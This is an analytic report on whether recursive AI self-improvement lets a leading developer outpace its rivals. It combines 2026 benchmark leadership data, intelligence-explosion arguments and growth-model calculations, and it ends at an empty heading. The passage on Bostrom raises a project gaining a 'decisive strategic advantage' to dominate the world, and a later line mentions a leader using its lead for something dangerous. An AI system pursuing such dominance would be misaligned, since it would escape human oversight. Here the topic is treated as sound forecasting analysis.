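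These figures describe individual models. A company often replaces its own leading model with a newer one, so it can stay in first place longer than any one model does. Going by the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI held first place from December 2025 to June 2026 with four successive models: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

In June, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had taken the lead for the first time since 2024, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. A later version of Epoch AI's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Each score has an uncertainty range several points wide, so some changes of leader may just be measurement error.

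Which developer leads also depends on the kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, which matters more for building AI systems, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

A clearer lead appeared on November 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 174 on the ECI, above the recent trend, against a revised 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The 5-point lead was equivalent to about twice the effective compute. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI contributions to research could be accelerating progress but caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that it had matched Fable 5.2's ECI score.

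Both companies had been developing their systems for months, so the eight-day gap between their releases is weak evidence of how far apart their research was. Either may also have had a better unreleased model.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another widely used ranking, gives a different order. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it until Fable 5.2 appeared, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, at a time when OpenAI led the ECI. After the November releases, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. High scores on either index are an imperfect guide to usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch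 AI expects of an employee.

The companies that traded first place in 2026 were all American and had large amounts of compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Compute was less decisive within the leading group. OpenAI spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025, yet Anthropic took the lead on the ECI twice in 2026.

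These frequent changes are evidence against the idea that having the best model already keeps a company in the lead. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that leading developers were perhaps gaining a noticeable but not decisive advantage from using AI in their own research. It expected the effect to grow within a few years, because the companies with the most chips can also run the most AI systems as researchers. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

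## How could self-improvement turn a small lead into a large one?

If two developers had the same chips, the one with the better model could still extend its lead by using that model to do AI research. The better model would find improvements sooner, and the developer would build them into the next model, which would then take over the research. This argument is about sixty years old, but the early versions were about machines in general and contained little about competing firms.

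### The classical argument

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion rested on the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore also surpass them at designing its successors. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

However, repeated improvements can add up to little. Suppose one machine is 10% better than its designer, the next is 5% better than that, and each later gain is half the one before. Even if this continued forever, the machines would never be more than about 21% better than the original designer. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink too quickly, and Good's argument includes no reason to expect such gains.

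In a 2008 debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky argued that economists' evidence of diminishing returns comes from research by human brains, which stayed the same while the problems got harder. A self-improving AI, he said, would become a better researcher as it went along. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had quantified a similar idea in 1985. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes his scenario, in which AI researchers run on the chips they are designing. If computing speed doubled in two years, the researchers would then work twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year, then the next in six months. After four years, their speed would be infinite. Nobody expects this to happen literally, because real chip makers need factories as well as researchers.

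Yudkowsky also pointed to evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but the two species' abilities differ enormously. He took this as evidence that a fairly small improvement in the design of a mind can have very large effects.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. As long as each split atom led to fewer than one further split on average, the reaction died out. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. He thought that an AI project might cross a similar threshold and go from unremarkable to far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he restated this as an open problem about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning using gains in intelligence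 to find further gains.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a simple formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Most of the effort comes from people at first but later from the system, so it then grows with the system's intelligence. If each further unit of intelligence is as hard to gain as the last, growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the growth in effort, and the system gains the same amount of intelligence every year. If the difficulty falls, the growth rate keeps rising.

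Bostrom also asked whether the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over its competitors, large enough to let it dominate the world. His answer depended on how long the takeoff lasted compared with the leader's head start. If the takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader will finish alone, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. The leading models of 2026 often stayed in first place for only a few weeks, so by this reasoning a takeoff would have to be very short for one company to finish alone.

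### A workforce of millions

Current versions of the argument focus more on a company running a vast number of AI researchers than on one machine rewriting itself. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems give the company a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better systems. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved system for research almost immediately, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

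Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, the compute that one leading developer already has could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They divide the tokens the developer can generate in a day by the tokens needed for a day's research. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and on a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million with a tenfold margin of error in each direction, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading developers now employ.

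The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than current ones, and that the company will use all of its inference compute for research and none for customers. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers a much less favourable start in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The first systems able to automate all AI research might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, although their costs would later fall. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that even an enormous group of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

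Two companies with the same chips could both have a large automated workforce, so the leader's advantage would come from better software, which lets the same chips do more research. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency improvements, a fully automated research workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

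The effect of the extra researchers is harder to estimate. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI newsletter Hyperdimensional, starts from an estimate that human researchers improve a developer's algorithmic efficiency by 400% a year. With ten times as many researchers, the gain might rise to 4,000%. But if people already find most of the improvements worth using, it might rise only to 480%. In that case, the first company to automate its research might barely increase its lead over its rivals.

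The best-known recent claim about a lasting lead is about countries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) for keeping advanced chips out of China. If China could not get millions of chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a while. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, he argued, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei presented this only as a possibility and said it was unclear whether the lead would last.

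In his scenario, a shortage of chips creates the gap and self-improvement helps preserve it, so the scenario does not show that a better model alone could hold off a rival with equal compute. One objection in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* is that China could steal the first such models almost at once, though it might lack the compute to run enough copies.

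### When the feedback speeds up

Forethought uses a toy model to show what determines whether progress accelerates. A company starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, but the company has twice as many researchers to write them, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In this model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling instead took three times as many papers as the last, progress would slow down, as in the earlier example of a fully automated company.

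Economists have a more general equation for the growth of technology, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI. Let A be the efficiency of a company's AI software and E its research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ measures how much more research gets done when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much research. If λ is lower, they do less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a given team can achieve.

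Once AI does all the research, the research effort depends on A as well. Let K be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many, so E = A × K, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (A × K)^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = K^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the company buys no more chips, K stays fixed and only A changes. Researchers usually describe how A's growth rate then changes using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. The growth rate rises over time if r is above 1, falls if r is below 1, and stays the same if r equals 1.

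To keep growing at the same rate, a company needs 2^(1/r) times as much research effort for each doubling of A as it needed for the previous one. Automation doubles the effort each time, because the number of AI researchers doubles along with A. If r is 0.8, the company needs about 2.4 times the effort, so growth slows. If r is 2, it needs only about 1.4 times the effort, so growth speeds up.

This equation leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments, the data used to train models and any tasks that still require people. It also treats a more capable AI system as equivalent to more of the old ones, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Ord points out that a model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of labour rather than in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors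 smarter.

### Two firms, six months apart

The same equation can describe a competition between two firms. Suppose each has computing power K and AI does all its research. The follower is on the same path as the leader but six months behind, and it copies nothing. At the start, the leader's efficiency is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. The table gives the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's.

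| λ − β | r, if λ = 1 | At the start | After one year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.90 | 1.48 | 1.16 after five years |
| 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 at any time |
| +0.5 | 2 | 1.62 | 2.59 | 6.55 after eighteen months |

The starting ratios differ because the leader's growth was slowing before the start in one case and speeding up in another. With equal training compute, the ratio of efficiencies equals the ratio of effective compute, and each tenfold difference corresponds to about 15 ECI points. The leader's advantage therefore grows from about 3 points to 12 when λ − β is +0.5, and shrinks from about 4 points to 1 when it is −0.5.

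In all of these cases, the follower stays six months behind the leader, because both firms follow the same rule from the same starting level of efficiency. The efficiency gap between them can still grow or shrink, because firms come to make more or less progress in six months than they did before. Ord similarly warns that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

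*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* offers rough guesses of the chance that such an explosion would compress years of AI progress into less than one year: about 60% for more than three years of progress and about 20% for more than ten. If progress averaged three times today's pace, a developer six months behind the leader would be missing eighteen months' worth of progress at today's pace. At ten times today's pace, it would be missing five years' worth.

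A shorter lag gives the leader a much smaller advantage. If the follower in the illustration were two months behind instead of six, a λ − β of +0.5 would raise the ratio from 1.19 to 2.3 after eighteen months. The leading companies of 2026 may have been less than two months apart.

The accelerating case also cannot continue for long. In the equation, both the leader's efficiency and the ratio between the firms become infinite after about 22 months. Ord explains why a real company would leave this path earlier. An AI system has to produce an improvement, and the company has to build it into a new system, before the new system can help find the next improvement. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. However large the improvement in each generation, efficiency can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

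The generation time probably has a minimum. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, though companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. Ord shows that if each generation eventually took a fixed minimum time and improved efficiency by a fixed percentage, growth would settle into a fast exponential. The ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's would then stop rising. For example, if the leader's growth rate levelled off at five times its starting value, a six-month lag would leave the follower with about a sixteenth of the leader's efficiency.

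Eventually progress would reach a limit. If that limit came from the hardware or the kind of AI that both firms used, the leader would reach it first and the follower would reach it six months later, closing the gap. Ord also considers limits that depend on the particular system that starts the process. In that case, two firms that started with different systems could stop at different levels, and the follower might never catch up.

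A company could also open a large but temporary technical lead with r below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and automation cuts the time that software efficiency takes to double from about six months to one. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in under a year. Suppose again that a follower is six months behind. When the leader automates its research, its software is twice as efficient as the follower's. By the time the follower automates its own research, the leader's software is about 14 times as efficient. The ratio falls to 3.3 six months later and to 1.8 a year after that. The leader might use those months to win customers or to do something more dangerous.

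Even when r is 1, a firm with more computing power can widen its lead. If λ and β are both 1 and the follower has half the leader's chips, its efficiency triples every two years while the leader's triples every year. If they started level, the leader would be nine times as efficient after four years. If β were 1.5 instead, r would be 0.67 and the gap would level off at fourfold. In both examples, self-improvement turns an advantage in chips into an advantage in software, so neither shows that owning the best model is enough to stay ahead.

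### Trade, rivals and gradual progress

Hanson's main objection was that Yudkowsky treated one project as if it were a whole economy. An economy does improve itself, since people use better tools to make better tools. But the improvements are mostly small and come from many places, and firms buy, license or copy them from one another. No company has ever out-innovated everyone else combined. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, but other countries were sharing in it within decades. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, with projects that traded knowledge and components overtaking a project that relied on its own improvements.

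In terms of the equation, Hanson's claim is that A is mostly shared across the industry rather than specific to each firm. If every improvement spread immediately, both firms would have the same A, and the ratio between them would be 1 for any value of r. The industry could accelerate without either firm pulling ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs could not easily exchange parts of their minds, and that a project with an important insight might keep it secret. Later events give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Google published the transformer in 2017, and all the leading developers built on it. Language models also needed vast amounts of accumulated human knowledge, which fits Hanson's view better than the idea of one brilliant program in an isolated laboratory. But each company trains its own large, general system instead of assembling one from parts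 bought from other developers, and the leading companies now publish much less about how they train their models.

Automation could weaken Hanson's comparison further. Earlier companies needed outside ideas because they employed only a tiny fraction of the people working on a problem. A developer with millions of capable AI researchers would need outside ideas less. It would still depend on other companies for chips and electricity. A large workforce trained in the same way might also overlook ideas that outsiders would find.

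Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that AI could lead to extremely fast progress but doubts that one project would suddenly pull far ahead of the others. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an AI system that is very good at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it, and companies will use the weaker systems as soon as they are worth using. By the time self-improvement becomes powerful, he argued, the leader will have rivals with nearly equal systems, and the world will already have changed a good deal. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

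Yudkowsky's evolutionary example is a possible reply, because apes with somewhat smaller brains than ours did not build somewhat smaller civilisations. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful. So far, the evidence from AI development fits Christiano's view better. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did only 1% of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision in March 2026, and by August that share had risen to the 26% mentioned earlier. The increase was very fast, but AI did not go straight from useless to fully autonomous.

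Even so, gradual progress might not keep rivals close. In the two-firm illustration, growth is smooth, weaker systems always come before stronger ones, and the follower starts with well over half of the leader's efficiency, but the gap widens when λ is greater than β. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an obscure project will suddenly overtake everyone, but a weaker reason to expect two leading companies to stay level.

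Another objection is that self-improvement would have to be the fastest way for a company to progress. Suppose that an AI system's capability depends equally on hardware, which its owner must buy, and software, which the system can improve itself, and that adding one without the other brings diminishing returns. The system would then progress fastest by spending half its effort on earning money for hardware and half on improving its software, at any fixed hardware price. A project that worked only on itself would fall behind one that also took part in the wider economy. The leader's progress would therefore depend on its customers and suppliers, as an ordinary firm's does.

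However, trade would not necessarily help the leader's rivals keep up. The leader would have good reason to sell its AI's work but keep its methods secret, because this would bring in money for more chips while revealing relatively little. If it licensed its methods, any company with enough money and chips could build a similar system.

The benefits of trade also take time. A company can start using better software within days, but it may wait years for a new data centre. It could rent existing computing power sooner, though its rivals would be trying to rent the same chips. If most of the acceleration happened within a few months, the leader might do better to turn customers away and use the freed chips for research.

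## Is the feedback strong enough to accelerate by itself?

AI systems already speed up AI research, but probably not enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues reached this conclusion in September 2026 by estimating the strength of each link in the feedback loop. Their estimates are rough, and some plausible changes to the numbers would reverse the conclusion.

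### A condition with three terms

Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself if

returns to research effort × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The returns to research effort are the quantity r from the previous section. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for their experiments.

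The condition follows from the earlier equation for the growth of technology. If research effort is proportional to A^s, where A is algorithmic efficiency and s is the product of the other two terms, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λs−β). This rate rises over time if λs > β, or equivalently if r × s > 1. In the fully automated company of the previous section, s is 1. While people still do much of the work, s is likely to be lower, because doubling the efficiency of software gives them better assistants, not twice as many colleagues.

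### The numbers so far

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year. They set r at 1 because staff numbers and the stock of chips have grown at about the same pace as efficiency.

The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency uses the ECI, which rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Because capability is defined as the exponential of the index, the elasticity is also about 6.5.

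Nobody has measured the remaining term, the response of research effort to capability, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for the feedback to accelerate by itself. They get 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from the older to the newer would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

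The paper then compares this with what Anthropic's engineers have reported. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive, and an influential study found that it made them less so. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087), well below the 15% needed.

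With these numbers, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. Doubling efficiency therefore raises research effort by just under half, but it would have to double research effort to reach the threshold. That would have required a speed-up of about twelvefold over those 16 points.

If λ and β are both 1, the exponent in the growth rate is now about −0.44. This is close to the −0.5 case in the two-firm illustration, where the leader's advantage shrank. In competition between equals, a better model would therefore help its owner, but not enough to make the lead grow.

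### How easily the answer could change

The table shows how the product changes with the size of the speed-up and with r. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a value above 1.

| Speed-up over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | r = 1 | r = 1.4 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Twofold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 9% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Eightfold | 14% | 0.84 | 1.18 | 1.77 |

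The smaller speed-ups come from a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The eightfold figure is the increase in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code does not necessarily mean more research, so eightfold is almost certainly too high.

Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. Engineers' work is only one part of research, and a company whose engineers work four times as fast still has to wait for its experiments. The calculation also pairs a speed-up from Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

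Company spending offers a check that does not depend on surveys. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers should reflect how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that share by the value of making AI researchers more capable relative to running more of them, which existing estimates put at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. Even the 9% figure implies a share of roughly 30–60%. The real shares are unknown, but salaries and experiments have taken most of the money until recently, so this method also suggests that 9% is too high. The 0.15–0.3 range is weakly supported, since it draws on 2023 research and combines two studies of different tasks.

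A better reason to think the feedback may be stronger than 0.56 is that the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more as models improve. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth about 17%–19%, which is above the threshold.

The value of r is no more certain. A tenfold annual gain in efficiency, the highest recent estimate, would raise r to 2.1 if research effort still tripled each year. That would be enough for acceleration to sustain itself with a fourfold speed-up. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, since OpenAI has increased the share of its research compute used for AI coding a hundredfold. If effort grew ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, r would be only 0.5.

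The 6.5 figure depends on an assumption that better methods and more chips are interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which they are not:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 does not increase capability until the company also buys more chips. Past data could make methods look powerful when their benefits depended on growing compute, and the progress of a company relying on software alone would then stall. But researchers may have focused on methods suited to large training runs because they expected more chips, and might find different methods if they didn't expect them.

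The calculation leaves out the revenue from better models. In an extended version, Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback to the research feedback, and the total has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. Since research contributes 0.56, economic feedback would have to contribute more than 0.44. If revenue contributed only by funding more training compute, each ECI point would have to raise it by about 7%. That may be achievable, but investors still fund most of AI developers' spending, and economic feedback is slower than research feedback.

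### A revised index

Epoch AI has changed how it calculates the ECI since Cunningham and colleagues made their calculation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 4, 2026 report on the switch to a Bayesian model, which Epoch AI says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The technique comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams.

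The answer does not depend on the size of a point, which is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and a version of GPT-5 a score of 150. Doubling every gap between scores would turn the 16 points into 32 and raise the slope from 6.5 to 13. Each point's value to researchers would halve, but so would the value it needs to have, so the product would still be 0.56.

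The answer would change if the revision narrowed the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 from 16 points to about 9 without changing the slope, because a fourfold speed-up would then reach the threshold. GPT-6 Astra's score moved by only 3 points around the time of the revision, so a narrowing of 7 points seems unlikely. The slope still needs a new estimate, because the current estimate of 6.5 comes from the old scores.

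### If AI did all the research

The most widely used estimates of r are more favourable to acceleration. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill considered what would happen if AI systems better than the best human researchers all worked on AI. For three subfields of AI research, they compared past gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, which they measured by counting the different people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

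All of these values are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and call for experiments.

Chan and colleagues use the averages from the three subfields, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, to work out how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes four and a half months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. If the first doubling took seven and a half months, the pace if efficiency triples each year, the same acceleration would take nearly two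 and a half years.

The average value of λ is suspiciously high, implying that twice as many researchers would achieve 2.6 times as much. Economists usually assume at most twice as much. One likely explanation is that researchers were also getting more compute. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias r upwards, since the estimates attribute to researchers gains that came from, or depended on, additional chips. Even if r were correct, setting λ to 1 and lowering β to keep r the same would lengthen the 17 months to about 23.

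Other errors could run in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, or in the software that lets models use tools. Author counts may be too low because they omit people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, or too high because they include people who contributed nothing. Economists have tested these equations mainly on industries that grew by a few percent a year, and the equations may not hold for growth many times faster.

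These estimates describe a company that has automated all of its research, while the 9% figure describes engineers using AI today, so the two are compatible. If r is 1.4, the same formula gives present feedback a strength of about 0.79, and full automation would raise it to 1.4 if nothing else held research back. The threshold lies between the two, where doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 64%. Acceleration could therefore begin while people still do part of the work. The next section examines how much a shortage of experimental compute would weaken this result.

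### Narrow acceleration and short spurts

The feedback loop requires only that AI get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate a narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, and their condition for acceleration depends only on the narrow one. AI could improve extremely quickly at programming and mathematics while making ordinary progress at work where good and bad answers are hard to tell apart. Ord doubts that current kinds of systems could succeed at work that a computer cannot check, even with unlimited effective compute.

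A company in this position might become much better than its rivals at building AI and still offer hospitals or law firms little that those rivals could not match. That could change if its systems discovered something more general. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while people use them.

Some measures can also make narrow progress look unlimited. Ord considers a system that fails once an hour, then once a day, then once a year. If it eventually stops failing, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate has only reached 100%. He thinks the same could happen with METR's time horizon, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer tasks METR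 tests, but it could still lack creativity or be slow to learn.

Acceleration could also turn out to be one of the growth spurts mentioned earlier. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Making it another ten times as efficient adds only 9% more, because the other process now uses nearly all the compute. The company might meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration during the early gains, then stop meeting it within a few months.

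Ord expects the quickest kinds of improvement to run out first. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that organises its work and connects it to tools, in seconds, but the gains are limited while the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. A burst of progress in one part of the process is therefore weak evidence that the whole process is about to accelerate.

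### Signs of acceleration

AI developers can see more of this process than outsiders can. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has released stronger models since. Its assessment still agrees with the calculation above, even though its engineers had reported large gains three months earlier. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. Their judgement relies on the same calculation, so it is not independent evidence.

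Forecasters have considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave it 8%. Both groups answered before most of the recent growth in AI coding.

Public measures show some acceleration. Chan and colleagues report that METR's time horizon used to double about every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024. However, developers were also buying more chips and hiring more people, so the faster progress is not evidence that AI was accelerating by itself. Compute spending is still rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

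*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind the ECI partly to detect sudden accelerations in capability. A steady rise in the index already represents exponential growth on the scale Cunningham and colleagues use, so an acceleration would show up as more points per year. Epoch AI says the paper tested only a simple case in which the trend changes at a single moment, and that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

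Acceleration might also be hard to see at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a similar threshold but includes the delay before a better model speeds up research. In the paper's model, with a feedback strength of 1.2 and a six-month delay, the effect of a small extra improvement could double no faster than about once every 23 months, however much research the company did. Ordinary growth in chips and staff could easily hide an effect that slow.

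In the model, an industry could also accelerate when none of its companies could do so alone. For example, two companies might each get feedback of 0.7 from their own improvements, which is too little to sustain acceleration. If each also gets 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published research, new hires or shared tools, the combined strength is 1.1 and both accelerate. A company that cut the other off would itself fall back to 0.7, so a leader that kept its methods secret could lose the acceleration along with its rival if secrecy also stopped it learning from others.

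## Would limits on compute preserve the old pattern?

A company that automates its research needs inference compute to run the AI researchers and experimental compute to test their ideas. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, but those researchers must still share the chips left for experiments. If experiments are the scarce input, the feedback loop weakens, and two firms with equal numbers of chips would probably stay close together.

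Experiments could become scarce if there were 20 million AI researchers, the number estimated earlier. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Even if OpenAI spent all of it on experiments, 20 million researchers would have $2,500 each for the year. At a typical price of $2 an hour, that is enough to rent one Nvidia H100 chip for about seven weeks.

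### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running models for users and $3 billion on what it called training. It also recorded a $1 billion charge for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and all research and development compute at $5 billion.

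Epoch AI estimated the cost of each final training run to find out how much of the $5 billion went into finished models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The final runs together cost about $500 million, which is the source of the earlier 10% figure. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The spending totals come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year.

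Two Chinese developers have since published their spending in order to sell shares. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 22.6% of the $141 million spent by MiniMax and 12.3% of the $216 million spent by Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computing than of the spending.

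Given these proportions, moving chips between uses would do little to relieve a shortage. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers and doing final training runs in 2024, it could have raised its other research spending by only about half.

Much less is known about the compute that runs AI researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a hundredfold increase in the share of research compute used for internal AI coding. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the starting share must have been 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect experiments, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would crowd many of them out. OpenAI also reported that its AI agents' internal token use rose 22-fold, and cautioned that such figures do not measure research progress.

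AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projected that a leading developer would use 35% of its compute for experiments by AI researchers but only 5–10% to run the researchers themselves. Another 20% would be used to generate training data.

But running agents is no longer cheap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every eight hours they work themselves. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at public prices. The same money would rent almost 150 H100 chips for a day of experiments, though OpenAI presumably pays less than the public price for tokens.

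Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that available compute had also increased substantially, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from the agents.

### More researchers, same chips

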